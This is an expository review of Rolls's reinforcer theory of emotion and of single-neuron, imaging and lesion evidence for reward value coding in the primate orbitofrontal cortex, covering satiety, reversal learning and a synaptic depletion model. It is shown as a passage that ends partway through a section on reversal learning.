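# Reward value coding in the orbitofrontal cortex and amygdala as evidence for reinforcer theories of emotion

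## What does the reinforcer theory of emotion claim, and what brain evidence would support it?

According to the reinforcer theory of emotion, emotions are states that rewards and punishers produce in animals, including humans. Edmund Rolls, a neuroscientist at the Oxford Centre for Computational Neuroscience and the University of Warwick, has developed the fullest version of the theory alongside decades of recordings from the brains of macaque monkeys. The theory appeals to experimenters because they can measure out a reward in millilitres and give or withhold it on cue, which they cannot do with an emotion such as joy. If the theory is right, the brain regions to study are those that compute the value of a stimulus. Rolls's main candidate is the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), the cortex on the underside of the frontal lobes, above the eyes.

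### The definition

Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, defines emotions as "states elicited by the presentation, termination, or omission of rewards and punishers", and says these states have particular functions. A reward is anything an animal will work to obtain, and a punisher is anything it will work to escape or avoid. Both are *instrumental reinforcers*, which are stimuli whose delivery, omission or termination, when it depends on an action, changes how likely that action is in future. The action must be arbitrary. For example, food is a reward for a rat that will learn either to raise or to lower its tail to get it. Light is not a reward for a plant that bends towards it, because bending is all the plant can do. Rolls (2014), in *Precis of Emotion and Decision-Making Explained*, describes reinforcers more briefly as the goals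 for action.

Ice cream is a reinforcer for a child who wants it, and getting it produces pleasure. If the child expects ice cream and it does not come, Rolls predicts frustration or anger if the child can do something about it, and sadness if not. He puts having a half-eaten cone taken away in the same class, so he predicts the same emotions under the same conditions. Punishers have the opposite effects. Pain, or a sign that pain is coming, produces fear, and relief follows when the pain stops or fails to arrive.

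Rolls draws these cases as a cross, with delivery on the vertical axis, non-delivery on the horizontal, and intensity increasing outwards from the centre. Each reinforcer has its own cross, because missing out on ice cream feels different from missing out on a caress. Rolls estimates that genes specify about 100 primary reinforcers, which need no learning. The list in Rolls (2023), *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, includes sweet taste, pain, flowers, group acceptance and solving intellectual problems. Secondary reinforcers, which gain value through association with primary ones, make many more emotions possible. The same touch on the arm from two different people can produce very different emotions, and a stimulus associated with both reward and punishment can produce conflict or guilt.

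Rolls counts this breadth as a strength, but it also means that a good fit to the emotions we already have names for is weak evidence for the theory. With a hundred primary reinforcers, any number of learned ones and free combination among them, it is hard to think of an emotion the theory could not explain after the fact. Rolls looks for better evidence in the brain.

### From stimulus to action

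According to Rolls, emotion comes between two stages of learning. In the first, the animal learns to associate a stimulus with a reward. A monkey that puts an unfamiliar object in its mouth and finds it sweet can learn in a single trial to reach for it the next time it appears. If the object later tastes of salt, the monkey stops reaching for it and may push it away. After this learning, the sight of the object has an *expected value*, which is the value it predicts, as distinct from the *outcome value* of the taste itself. The emotion is the state that the sight now produces, such as pleasure, and it makes the animal want to act.

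Then the animal has to learn how to get the reward, such as by picking the fruit or, for a person, buying it in a shop. Rolls calls this action–outcome learning. It is often slower, since the animal may have to try several actions before one works. Learning values and actions separately makes behavior more flexible. Once the animal knows that something is worth having, it can use any action that gets it, and it can compare several rewards before acting.

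In this scheme, motivation is the state while a reward is still to come, and emotion is the state after the reward, or a learned sign of it, has arrived or failed to arrive. The distinction is not very sharp, because the sight of food is a sign that has arrived, but the food itself is still to come. Rolls also accepts that emotions can motivate.

The definition excludes two kinds of behaviour, habits and classically conditioned reflexes. The standard test for a habit is *devaluation*, which means lowering the worth of a reward, usually by feeding the animal that food until it is full. An animal acting to get the food will not respond the next time the stimulus appears, but an animal with a well-worn habit will. Rolls holds that the habitual response comes with little emotion and few of its bodily signs, such as a raised heart rate. In a classically conditioned reflex, the stimulus triggers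 the response directly, with no goal or state in between, as when Pavlov's bell makes a dog salivate. Rolls puts freezing to a tone that predicts a shock in the same class. This is a large exclusion because a great deal of research on the brain and fear has used this freezing response, and someone who thinks the freezing rat is frightened will not readily accept it.

### The regions and their names

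The inferior temporal visual cortex lies along the lower part of the temporal lobe, at the end of the visual pathway that identifies objects. The insular taste cortex, the first cortical area to process taste, lies in the insula, a sheet of cortex folded beneath the frontal and temporal lobes. The amygdala is a group of nuclei deep in the temporal lobe that link stimuli to rewards and threats and drive bodily and defensive responses. The anterior cingulate cortex is on the inner face of each hemisphere and includes areas 24, 25 and 32.

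Rolls arranges these regions and the OFC in three tiers. Tier 1, which includes the inferior temporal cortex and the insular taste cortex, represents what a stimulus is, regardless of its reward value. Tier 2, the OFC and amygdala, represents that value. Tier 3 uses the value to produce output. The anterior cingulate learns which actions obtain the reward, the basal ganglia (a set of nuclei beneath the cortex) form habits, other pathways change bodily responses such as heart rate, and in humans a route to the language regions lets people report how they feel. The anatomy is consistent with this scheme, since the OFC receives input from the end of every sensory pathway that identifies stimuli.

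In *The Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Rolls (2025) supports the tiers with three findings. When monkeys eat to fullness, responses to the food hardly change in Tier 1 but fall to zero in Tier 2. Learning that links stimuli to rewards takes place mainly in Tier 2. The brain damage that changes human emotion is mostly in the OFC and amygdala, or in the cingulate cortex of Tier 3. Rolls limits the scheme to primates because he regards the rodent brain as organised so differently that results from rats and mice provide little evidence about humans.

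Anatomists number the areas of the OFC by the appearance of their cell layers. *Cytoarchitectonic, receptor distribution and functional connectivity analyses of the macaque frontal lobe* describes Walker's macaque map, in which area 11 lies towards the front of the orbital surface, areas 13 and 12 lie behind it, with 13 nearer the midline, and area 14 covers the curve where the orbital surface turns up into the inner wall. Few dispute these numbers, but different laboratories use "medial" and "lateral" for different areas. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, avoids part of the confusion by calling areas 11 and 13 "central". In the lesion study *Local and global reward learning in the lateral frontal cortex*, the "lateral" lesions fall mainly on areas that Rolls calls medial.

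| Areas | Rolls | Barack | *Local and global reward learning in the lateral frontal cortex* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 13 | medial OFC | central OFC | lateral OFC |
| 12 | lateral OFC | lateral OFC | neighbouring cortex, which the "lateral" lesion may partly include |
| 14 | ventromedial prefrontal cortex | medial OFC | medial OFC |

Some researchers place area 12 in the "ventrolateral prefrontal cortex" rather than the lateral orbitofrontal cortex (OFC). *The orbitofrontal cortex: reward, emotion and depression* says this has confused research on the area's function. Two papers can therefore seem to contradict each other about the "lateral OFC" when they describe different tissue, and only the area numbers show whether they do.

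### What each method can establish

Most of the evidence for value coding in the OFC began with single-neuron recording. The experimenter lowers a fine electrode into a monkey's cortex and counts the impulses of one cell while the monkey looks, tastes or chooses. This is the most direct way to see what information a cell carries, and it can separate neighbouring cells that do different things. Functional brain imaging is much coarser because it measures changes in blood oxygen, which reflect the combined activity of a great many neurons over seconds. But it works in people, who can say how pleasant they find a taste.

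Both methods yield correlations. A neuron's firing may track the value of a food even when the animal's choices depend on a different region. Bell and Bultitude (2018) argue in *Methods matter* that to show a region contributes to a function, researchers must interfere with it and measure a change in behaviour. Clever analysis of imaging data does not remove this need. Rolls's group estimated the direction of influence between brain regions in 171 people from time lags in the regions' activity, but Rolls grants that lags alone cannot prove cause.

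Studies of interference with the human brain mostly rely on accidental damage. Strokes follow the blood vessels and injuries vary in location, so the damage doesn't match the borders between areas 11, 12 and 13. Patients also differ in age and health, and researchers often first see them weeks or years after the damage, when the brain may already have reorganised. Magnetic stimulation through the scalp can briefly disrupt a region, but when Bell and Bultitude wrote, it reached only the top and sides of the cortex, not the OFC.

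In monkeys, the experimenter chooses where and when to make a lesion. There are two main ways to make a permanent lesion. For an *aspiration* lesion, the surgeon removes tissue by suction. The surgeon can see the target and remove a large area almost completely, but grey and white matter look much alike, so the suction also tends to cut nerve fibres that only pass through the area. For an *excitotoxic* lesion, the experimenter injects a poison such as ibotenic acid, which overstimulates local cells until they die. This largely spares passing fibres, but the extent of the damage is harder to confirm.

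The choice of lesion method can reverse a conclusion. Bell and Bultitude describe a case from memory research in which Mishkin removed the amygdala and hippocampus of monkeys by aspiration (suction). Removing either structure alone had little effect, but removing both badly impaired the monkeys' ability to recognise objects, so the two structures seemed to share this function. However, reaching them required damaging the neighbouring perirhinal and entorhinal cortex. Later lesions of that cortex alone produced similar impairments, while excitotoxic lesions of the amygdala and hippocampus produced none. Aspiration of the OFC carries a similar risk of damaging nearby fibres that supply other parts of the prefrontal cortex.

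Even a clean lesion can disrupt a behavior that doesn't require the damaged region. In another case Bell and Bultitude discuss, Otchy and colleagues temporarily silenced a small nucleus in zebra finches, and the birds' song broke down. The song also broke down after the nucleus was permanently removed, but it recovered within a day or two, as activity returned to normal in a second region that receives input from the nucleus. The birds could sing without the nucleus, but its sudden loss had disrupted the second region, which they did need for singing.

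### The inference to test

If emotions are states that reinforcers elicit, and the brain has a stage that produces those states, that stage ought to pass four tests.

1. It should follow *current value*. Its neurons should respond to a food while the animal wants it and fall silent when the animal is full, although the food itself is the same.
2. It should *update* when values change. If the experimenter exchanges the rewarded and unrewarded stimuli, responses should switch too, and soon enough to guide the new choice.
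3. It should track *reported feeling*, so that activity rises and falls with people's own ratings of pleasantness.
4. *Damage* to it should alter emotion, and not only performance on laboratory tasks.

Passing the first two tests would not show that a region is involved in emotion, because any theory on which animals choose by comparing values predicts a region that would pass them. One example is Padoa-Schioppa's neuroeconomic theory of choice, which Barack describes as assigning the valuing of options to areas 11 and 13. Recordings from monkeys, however good, therefore cannot distinguish Rolls's view from a theory in which emotion plays no part. Distinguishing them requires the reports of healthy people and the changes in patients, and both come from the less precise methods.

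If the OFC turned out to be unnecessary for updating value, that would also be awkward for Rolls, though perhaps less than one might expect. He could assign that role to another region and keep his definition of emotion unchanged. The definition is operational, meaning that it fixes how a word is used so that experiments can be done, and definitions of this kind more often turn out to be useful or not useful than false.

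All four results could hold and the definition would still be open to dispute. They would show that the brain has a stage that tracks reward value and that this stage matters to emotional life, but not that emotion is simply the state that reinforcers elicit. Kupfermann (2000), in *Reward*, objects that the definition conflates emotion with learning, which is separable from it, and so may deny emotion to simple animals that learn little. Kupfermann would rather define emotions as states that optimise the performance of behaviour. *Emotion, representation, and consciousness* (2000) objects more broadly that the concepts of reinforcement and causation are not enough to define emotion. Rolls also allows that the states which guide goal-directed action may not be conscious. He ties conscious feeling to a separate capacity for reasoning about one's own thoughts, and calls the case for that link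 "a plausibility argument only". A reader who thinks an emotion must be felt could therefore accept every recording and lesion result and still say that Rolls has defined something other than emotion.

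## Do orbitofrontal neurons signal what a food is or what it is worth?

Feeding a monkey until it is full can show whether a neuron follows a food's current value or codes its identity, because fullness lowers the food's value without changing what the food is. From the 1970s onwards, Rolls's group applied this test to macaque neurons at successive stages of the pathways for taste, sight and smell. Most of the OFC food neurons it tested stopped responding or responded much less once the monkey was full. However, many of the tested neurons also distinguish one food from another, and some do not follow value at all.

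### How satiety turned out to be specific

The first clue came from the lateral hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps control feeding. Rolls (2024), in *Hippocampal Discoveries*, recalls recording from a neuron there that responded to the taste of food. When he took a peanut out of his lab coat to thank the monkey for cooperating, the neuron fired strongly at the sight of it, before the monkey could reach for it. His group later showed that such neurons gradually stop responding as the monkey eats until it is full.

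On another day the monkey had drunk fruit juice until the neuron no longer responded to juice. Rolls offered it a peanut, and the neuron responded strongly. He fed it peanuts until that response also stopped. When he then offered a piece of banana, the neuron fired again and the monkey ate the banana eagerly.

*Sensory-specific satiety* is this fall in the reward value of a food just eaten, which is greater than the fall for foods not eaten. A meal was already known to make food less attractive in general. In 1973, Duclaux and colleagues found that the smells of meat, cheese and fish became less pleasant after a meal, while those of lavender and ink did not (described in Critchley and Rolls, 1996, *Hunger and Satiety Modify the Responses of Olfactory and Visual Neurons*). The monkey experiments showed that the loss also depends on which food the animal has eaten.

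Rolls then tried the same thing on Oxford undergraduates in practical classes. Their pleasantness ratings fell most for the food they had just eaten, and variety made them eat more. In later experiments, people ate more of a food when it came in several flavours, colours, shapes or textures, which suggests that the effect depends on the food's sensory properties and not only on its nutrients. Smelling a food for about as long as a meal lasts, without tasting it, also makes the smell somewhat less pleasant. Rolls and a colleague found a longer-lasting form of the effect in an Ethiopian refugee camp.

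People who have eaten a food until they are full rate its taste as almost as strong as before but much less pleasant. The brain must therefore represent strength and pleasantness separately somewhere, and this separation was unlikely to begin in the hypothalamus, which receives signals that other regions have already processed. Rolls looked for the source first in the amygdala, where responses followed the monkeys' preferences less closely, and then in the OFC.

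### The route from tongue to cortex

Taste receptors send signals along three nerves to the nucleus of the solitary tract, a group of cells in the brainstem. The signals then pass to a small taste area in the thalamus, deep in the middle of the brain, and then to the primary taste cortex, which lies at the front of the insula and in the neighbouring frontal operculum, the fold of the frontal lobe that partly covers the insula.

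The next stage of taste processing is towards the back and outer side of the OFC. Rolls, Yaxley and Sienkiewicz (1990), in *Gustatory Responses of Single Neurons in the Caudolateral Orbitofrontal Cortex*, located it by recording from 3,120 neurons, and analysed 49 that responded to taste. To find this area's inputs, they injected a tracer that travels backwards along nerve fibres. It labelled cells in the insula and operculum but not in the taste area of the thalamus, which places this part of the OFC one step beyond the primary taste cortex.

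Rolls (1989), in *Information Processing in the Taste System of Primates*, compares how selective the neurons are at each stage, using four standard tastes: sweet, salt, sour and bitter. The measure is

H = −k Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of a neuron's total response that taste i produces, and k scales the result so that equal responses to all four tastes give 1. A neuron that responds to a single taste scores 0. One that responds equally to two tastes and not at all to the others scores 0.5.

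| Stage | Mean breadth of tuning (H) | Response to a food after the monkey has eaten it to fullness |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus of the solitary tract | 0.87 | unchanged |
| Taste area of the thalamus | 0.73 | no direct test; Rolls infers no change |
| Frontal operculum | 0.67 | unchanged |
| Insula | 0.56 | unchanged |
| Outer rear OFC | 0.39 | falls to the spontaneous rate |

Single neurons therefore become more selective for particular tastes all the way to the OFC, which is also the stage at which value appears. Some of this selectivity may reflect the patch of cortex sampled, where no neuron responded strongly to the sour or bitter solution. Later recordings nearby included neurons that did, as well as some broadly tuned neurons.

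Rolls argues that it is useful for the brain to identify a taste before satiety changes the response to it. In the brainstem, 84% of taste neurons respond to at least three of the four tastes. If eating sugar until full reduced these neurons' responses, the monkey would also become less sensitive to salt and bitterness, and might fail to detect a poison. Satiety can be specific to one taste only if it acts after the tastes are represented separately. Being able to identify food when full also lets the monkey learn where to find it later.

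### Feeding a monkey to fullness

Yaxley, Rolls and Sienkiewicz (1988), in *The Responsiveness of Neurons in the Insular Gustatory Cortex*, describe the slow procedure used in the satiety experiments. A monkey that has gone about 18 hours without food or water sits in a chair while an electrode records from one neuron. The experimenter puts half a millilitre of each test solution on the monkey's tongue in turn, rinsing with water in between, and counts the neuron's impulses over the next five seconds. The monkey then drinks 50 ml of one of the solutions from a syringe, and the experimenter repeats the series.

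At each step the experimenter also scores the monkey's behaviour. A score of +2 means that the monkey reaches for the solution and licks avidly. A score of 0 means that it swallows what is put in its mouth but makes no effort to get more, and −2 means that it clenches its teeth and pushes the solution away with its hands. The experimenter keeps feeding the monkey until the score is close to −2, well past the point where a monkey would stop working for food. This typically takes five steps and about an hour.

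In the orbitofrontal experiment that Rolls reported in 1989, a neuron in a hungry monkey responded to both a 20% glucose solution and blackcurrant juice. As the monkey drank the glucose in 50 ml steps and came to reject it, the neuron's response to glucose fell to its spontaneous rate, the rate at which it fires with no stimulus. Its response to blackcurrant juice barely changed. The same happened in seven experiments with glucose. In two others, the monkey drank its fill of fruit juice instead, and the responses to juice fell while those to glucose did not. Neurons that responded to water also stopped responding to it once the monkey had drunk enough.

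The second food is the important control, because a drowsy monkey or a drifting electrode would have weakened both responses. The switch between glucose and juice also shows that the decline does not come from one solution always losing its effect with repetition while the other lasts. The second food does not rule out that the tongue, or some early stage of the pathway, had become less sensitive to sugar in particular. Testing that required recordings from those earlier stages.

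In the insula, Yaxley and colleagues tested seven neurons in two monkeys, one neuron per experiment, with glucose, blackcurrant juice or mashed banana. The monkeys went from eager acceptance to rejection as before, but the average response to the food they had eaten fell by only 2.1%, which was not statistically significant. Experiments in the brainstem and frontal operculum had the same result. Rolls (2017), in *Evolution of the Emotional Brain*, counts 17 such experiments across the insula and operculum, none showing a reduction. Neurons in the inferior temporal cortex also continued to respond to the sight of food after the monkey was full. Their responses persisted, too, when an object changed from a sign of reward to a sign of punishment.

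Seventeen neurons is a small sample for so general a conclusion. If the responses of half of all primary taste neurons changed with satiety, a random sample of 17 would almost certainly include some of them. If only one in ten did, the sample would miss them all about one time in six. Yaxley and colleagues allowed for this, and claimed only that modulation by hunger is not a characteristic property of insular neurons. The recordings are therefore good evidence that satiety does not silence the primary taste cortex, but weaker evidence that the region contains no value signal.

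Brain imaging in humans supports the same conclusion but does not settle it. Activity in the insular taste area rises with how intense people say a taste is, not with how pleasant they find it. When people ate a food to fullness, the OFC's response to that food fell and the insula's did not. But Rolls sets a demanding standard for coding value, since he is looking for a region where the response falls to zero, as pleasantness does, and not for one "where there may be small changes". This standard makes sense for explaining why food stops being pleasant, but it also means that a weak value signal in the insula would not count against his scheme. Imaging averages over many neurons, so a minority of value neurons among a majority that code identity would produce a small change of this kind.

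Rolls and Grabenhorst (2008), in *The orbitofrontal cortex and beyond*, report that attending to a stimulus's pleasantness alters activity in the OFC, while attending to its intensity alters activity in earlier areas. The division between intensity and pleasantness in imaging studies may therefore depend partly on what the experimenter asks the volunteer.

### The smell and sight of food

Smell reaches the OFC by a shorter route. The olfactory bulb projects to the pyriform cortex, the primary cortical area for smell, which projects directly to area 13a at the back of the OFC. In humans, activity in the pyriform cortex correlates with an odour's intensity, and activity in the OFC with its pleasantness. There is less evidence from single neurons in macaques for smell than for taste. Rolls and Grabenhorst wrote in 2008 that nobody yet knew whether the OFC was the first stage in the macaque at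 which an odour's value appears.

Taste, smell and visual signals converge in the OFC. Among neurons near the orbitofrontal taste area that responded to at least one of the three, 47% responded only to taste, 12% only to smell and 10% only to sight. The other 31% or so responded to two of them, most often taste and sight. Such a neuron might fire both to a sweet taste and to the picture that signals sweet juice. Neurons in the primary taste cortex do not respond to odours or to the sight of food.

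Critchley and Rolls repeated the satiety test with odours on a cotton bud and with foods that the monkey could see but not yet taste. When the monkey was hungry, one neuron fired 26.7 times a second in response to the odour of blackcurrant. After the monkey had drunk its fill of blackcurrant juice, the rate fell to 17, the same as with no odour. The neuron's response to banana odour rose from 29 to 36.

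The responses of seven of the nine odour neurons fell significantly, and the fall was specific to the food eaten. An eighth neuron came close to showing this effect, and the ninth, which responded to many kinds of odours, did not change. Eight of the nine visual neurons showed the same effect for the sight of food. Two of the visual neurons fired most when food moved away from the monkey. One of these stopped responding to the removal of the juice syringe once the monkey had had enough juice, but still responded to the removal of a banana.

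The count of eight includes one neuron, tested with monosodium glutamate (a savoury solution), whose result narrowly missed significance in Critchley and Rolls's detailed report. The responses of the odour and visual neurons that changed fell on average to 30% of their original level, although Rolls later described orbitofrontal responses as falling to zero. The group had selected these neurons because they responded well to food, so the proportions apply to food neurons and not to the OFC as a whole.

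### Orbitofrontal neurons that code identity

The responses of some OFC neurons do not depend on reward, at least in the tests that experimenters have used. In one task, a monkey smelled an odour that signalled either sweet glucose or unpleasant salt water. Rolls and Grabenhorst report that 65% of the neurons in the orbitofrontal smell areas responded to an odour in the same way whichever taste it was associated with, while the taste influenced the responses of the other 35%. Satiety could still change a neuron's response to an odour even if the associated taste did not. Even so, a large share of these neurons seem to carry information about what the odour is and not about what it predicts.

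Not all taste neurons follow satiety either. Rolls and Grabenhorst say that "many but not all" of those in area 13 respond less to a food the monkey has eaten to fullness. Nine years later Rolls wrote that "almost all" taste neurons across the whole width of the orbitofrontal cortex stop responding, and cited some of the same recordings. The earlier wording is safer, because one of the studies behind both statements, from another laboratory, led by Pritchard, found increases as well as decreases in responses after satiety.

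Orbitofrontal neurons that follow value usually code a food's identity too. The blackcurrant neuron of Critchley and Rolls responded well to banana and blackcurrant and poorly to mango and onion, and satiety removed only one of its responses. Other orbitofrontal neurons distinguish foods by their fattiness or by how thick they feel in the mouth. Each smell neuron carries little information about which odour is present, but the information grows steadily with the number of neurons sampled. A typical orbitofrontal food neuron is therefore best described as responding to certain foods only when the monkey wants them.

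This mixture of identity and value suits Rolls's theory better than a pure value signal would, since a neuron that fired equally for anything good could not produce a different emotion for each reinforcer. But it blurs the boundary between his Tier 1 and Tier 2, because OFC neurons still signal what the food is. The difference is that hunger and satiety begin to affect the response at the OFC.

A neuron's responses through different senses do not always change together. Critchley and Rolls found one neuron that responded to the sight, smell and taste of food. After the monkey had drunk its fill of blackcurrant juice, the neuron responded less to the juice in all three senses. It also responded less to the sight and smell of banana, although the monkey had not eaten any. But its response to the taste of banana rose sharply. In the neuron that the group tested with monosodium glutamate, the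 response to the sight of the syringe fell from 56.5 to 40.1 impulses a second, but the response to the taste stayed the same.

### A model of how value fades

In *Reward-specific satiety and reward-specific motivation*, Rolls, Zhang and Feng (2025) propose, by elimination, that satiety for a particular food arises at the synapses onto orbitofrontal neurons. The neurons themselves cannot be fatigued, because they still fire to other foods, and the cells in the taste and visual cortex that supply them fire as much as before. In their account, each impulse uses up a little of the chemical transmitter in the terminal of the incoming fibre, so eating one food for many minutes weakens the connections that carry its signal but not those for other foods. Rolls had suggested much the same in 1989, with an effect that takes several minutes to build up and lasts from half an hour to two hours. The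 newer work models the idea with equations and a simulated network.

The network has two layers of 100 excitatory neurons. Layer 1 stands for a region such as the insular taste cortex, and layer 2 for the OFC. Ten of the layer 2 neurons receive connections from every neuron in layer 1. The first food activates neurons 1 to 10 of layer 1 and the second food activates neurons 11 to 20, so the two foods reach the same value neurons through different synapses. If x is the fraction of transmitter left in a terminal, then

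dx/dt = (1 − x)/τ − X x Σ δ(t − tₖ)

The first term refills the terminal, with a time constant τ of 2,000 seconds. The second removes a fraction X of what is left when each impulse arrives, at time tₖ. Rolls and colleagues set X at 0.0001 and made the strength of each synapse proportional to x. They presented the first food for 400 seconds and the second for another 400. The ten value neurons fired less and less during the first food, fired strongly again when the second began, and then slowed again.

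A second, much faster process in the same synapses has the opposite effect. Calcium builds up in the terminal and makes it release more transmitter for a few seconds, so the value neurons fire more strongly from about two to eight seconds after a new food arrives. Rolls and colleagues use this to explain why a first salted nut makes people want another. They suggest that it keeps an animal at one source of food instead of leaving as soon as the food's value drops a little.

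The simulation shows that the mechanism could work, but it is not independent evidence that it does, because Rolls and colleagues chose X and τ to reproduce the known time course of satiety. Even with those values, the model does not quite produce a complete loss of response. At 40 impulses a second, the top of the range they treat as realistic, about a quarter of the transmitter remains after 400 seconds, and x never falls below about a ninth. At 10 impulses a second, about 70% remains after the same time. Something else, such as a threshold in the receiving neuron, must eliminate the remaining response. The model also leaves out signals from the stomach and gut, which contribute to full satiety, as Rolls and colleagues accept.

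The theory predicts that the synapses from taste and visual cortex onto orbitofrontal value neurons weaken far more slowly than the synapses in models of short-term memory, which physiologists could measure directly. Eating one food should also partly sate people for other foods with a similar taste or texture, because these foods share synapses, and human eating experiments have found this effect. Prolonged smelling alone should make a food's smell less pleasant, and it does.

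Other findings fit the depletion account less well. When a monkey is full of one food and tastes a second, the neurons' response to the first can partly return, until a little more of that food abolishes it again. Rolls and colleagues leave this for future work. The cells that Critchley and Rolls described are harder to explain. The monkey that drank monosodium glutamate had been tasting it throughout the meal, so the taste synapses should have been among the most depleted, yet in that neuron only the response to the sight of the syringe fell. Depletion also cannot explain why the response to the taste of uneaten banana grew. The argument by elimination is also incomplete, because the OFC has other inputs. The amygdala sends fibres to the orbitofrontal taste area, and a signal from there, or from the gut by some other route, might suppress responses to particular foods. Damage to the OFC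 impairs monkeys' adjustment to devalued food, but that would be expected on any of these accounts.

Rolls and colleagues extend the idea to almost all rewards, but hold that punishers never lose their force in this way. This makes evolutionary sense, since an animal that got used to pain would soon be injured. But the satiety recordings used food and water, so they don't show whether touch or company also loses value in this way.

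### Whether rats are different

Rolls limits his scheme to primates partly because taste signals take a different route in rats. In macaques, he explains, they must pass through the thalamus and cortex before they reach the regions that control feeding. In rats, most taste neurons in the nucleus of the solitary tract send signals to another brainstem area, the parabrachial nucleus, which connects directly to the hypothalamus and amygdala. Satiety signals reduce the rat's taste responses by around 30% at the first relay. Rolls concludes that rats do not clearly separate perceiving a food from valuing it. He adds that most of the primate OFC is granular cortex, which has a distinct layer of small cells, and that rats may have no equivalent. On this view, shared by the neuroscientists Preuss, Passingham and Wise, what others call the rat OFC corresponds only to the rearmost parts of the primate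 OFC.

The anatomical differences are substantial, but the comparison of satiety effects is weaker than it appears. The monkeys ate until they were full, whereas much of the evidence from the rat brainstem comes from physical and chemical signals of satiety, such as distending the stomach or giving hormones. In their own work on monkeys, Yaxley and colleagues warned that effects under such artificial conditions may reveal little about normal satiety. There is some evidence that satiety also lowers responses further along the rat's pathways, including in the insula and amygdala. But a 30% reduction in the brainstem leaves most of the response intact, so by the standard that Rolls applies to the human insula, the rat's brainstem would not count as coding value either.

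His explanation of why primates keep identity and value apart has a similar problem. Rats also need to detect poison when they are full and to remember where they found food. If they can do both with value mixed in from the first relay, neither task requires separating identity from value.

Rats and primates also have similarities. Rolls accepts that rats share the rearmost areas of the primate OFC, including area 13a, where smell enters. Some macaque OFC neurons respond to a particular odour only while it predicts reward, and Rolls and Grabenhorst note that Schoenbaum and colleagues found a counterpart in rats. The most direct way to settle the matter would be to run the 1989 experiment on both species. Each animal would eat one food until it refused more and then be offered a second, while researchers recorded from neurons along the taste pathway from the solitary tract to the OFC.

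## How quickly do orbitofrontal neurons change when rewards are swapped?

Satiety takes about an hour to lower the value of a food, but an experimenter can change the value of a picture from one trial to the next by changing what follows it. Most OFC neurons that distinguish a rewarded picture from a punished one change their responses to match the new outcomes, in some cases after a single trial. Neurons that distinguish odours change less often and more slowly. A few other OFC neurons fire when an expected reward does not arrive, and Rolls links these to frustration and anger.

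### Swapping juice and salt water

Thorpe, Rolls and Maddison (1983), in *The Orbitofrontal Cortex: Neuronal Activity in the Behaving Monkey*, recorded from 494 OFC neurons in three rhesus monkeys and tested 463 of them in a visual discrimination task. A tone and a small red light prompted the monkey to look at a shutter, which opened half a second later to show one of two stimuli, such as a green one or a blue one. If the monkey licked a tube while green was showing, it got about 0.2 ml of fruit juice, but if it licked for blue, it got the same amount of unpleasantly salty water. The monkey therefore only had to decide whether to lick.

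At some point the experimenter swaps the two outcomes (the *reversal*). The monkey licks for green as usual, tastes salt, and has to discover that blue now brings juice. All three monkeys learned to do this quickly.

Forty of the neurons fired differently to the two stimuli, 33 of them more strongly to the one that signalled juice. Thorpe and colleagues followed 21 of the 40 through a reversal. Thirteen switched, so that a neuron that had fired more to green now fired more to blue. Two still fired more to the same colour as before. The other six were *conditional*. For example, one fired to green while green brought juice, to neither colour after the reversal, and to green again when the experimenter restored the original pairing.

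The 13 neurons that switched began to distinguish the stimuli about 250 milliseconds after the shutter opened, compared with about 140 milliseconds for the other eight. The monkey's tongue usually reached the tube after 350 to 450 milliseconds, so even the slower signal came early enough to guide the lick. Thorpe and colleagues suggest that the three types of neuron may represent successive stages of processing, from what the stimulus is to what it currently means.

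One orbitofrontal neuron changed its response to the sight of a syringe after a single trial. At first the monkey drank glucose from the syringe, and the neuron did not respond to seeing it. On the fifth trial the experimenter gave salt water from the same syringe, and on the sixth the neuron fired as soon as the syringe appeared. When glucose came back, the response faded more gradually. Thorpe and colleagues tested three such neurons this way, and all three changed their responses when the syringe's contents changed.

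Few of these cells respond to reward in general. Only two of the 40 neurons that distinguished the stimuli in the task also responded to the sight of food, and neither responded to every food. The cells track the value of particular things, much as the satiety neurons do.

### Odours change more slowly

Rolls, Critchley and colleagues (1996), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Neurons*, ran a similar task with smells. The monkey smelled either amyl acetate or cineole for one second. Licking in response to one odour brought a sweet solution, and licking in response to the other brought salt water. Of 28 neurons that distinguished the odours, 19 (68%) changed their responses after the pairings were reversed, but only seven reversed fully. The other 12 then responded about equally to both odours. For comparison, they tested 17 visual neurons in the same monkeys, using a triangle and a square.

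| Neurons tested | Reversed fully | Lost their preference | Did not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 visual (Thorpe and colleagues) | 13 (62%) | 6 (29%) | 2 (10%) |
| 17 visual (Rolls and colleagues) | 12 (71%) | 4 (24%) | 1 (6%) |
| 28 odour (Rolls and colleagues) | 7 (25%) | 12 (43%) | 9 (32%) |

The monkeys were slower with odours too, taking 75 trials on average to reverse their licking, compared with 14 for the pictures. One odour neuron stopped distinguishing the odours before it reversed, and showed the opposite preference only after 60 to 80 trials. Neurons that reversed usually followed this pattern, so some of the 12 neurons that lost their preference may have been partway through a slow reversal when the recording ended.

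Rolls and colleagues think the slowness is useful because an animal needs flavours, which combine taste and smell, to stay the same from one meal to the next, whereas the meaning of a sight or gesture can change at any moment. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The monkeys may simply have found the odour task harder.

In both tasks the neurons usually changed before the behaviour did, or at about the same time. This would be expected if the neurons guide the choice, but neurons and behaviour were judged by different standards. A neuron counted as changed once its response differed reliably from its level before the reversal, while the monkey had to reach 85% correct. Even if both began to change together, the neuron would often have seemed to change first.

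### Why switching in one trial matters

Suppose that an animal stores a value for each stimulus, 1 for green and 0 for blue. After each trial it moves the value V a fixed fraction α of the way towards the latest outcome r, which is 1 for juice and 0 for salt water:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The fraction α is the learning rate. If α is 0.2 and the animal updates both values on every trial, a reversal has the following effect.

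| Trials since the reversal | Value of green | Value of blue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

The values of the two stimuli cross only after the fourth trial, whereas an animal that has learned the rule "if one stimulus is no longer rewarded, the other one is" switches on the trial after the first missed reward.

The example is easier for the slow learner than the monkeys' task, in which only one stimulus appears at a time and the monkey gets no information about blue unless it licks when blue appears. An animal that learned only from what it tasted would stop licking for green after four salty drops, and would then have no reason except curiosity to try blue.

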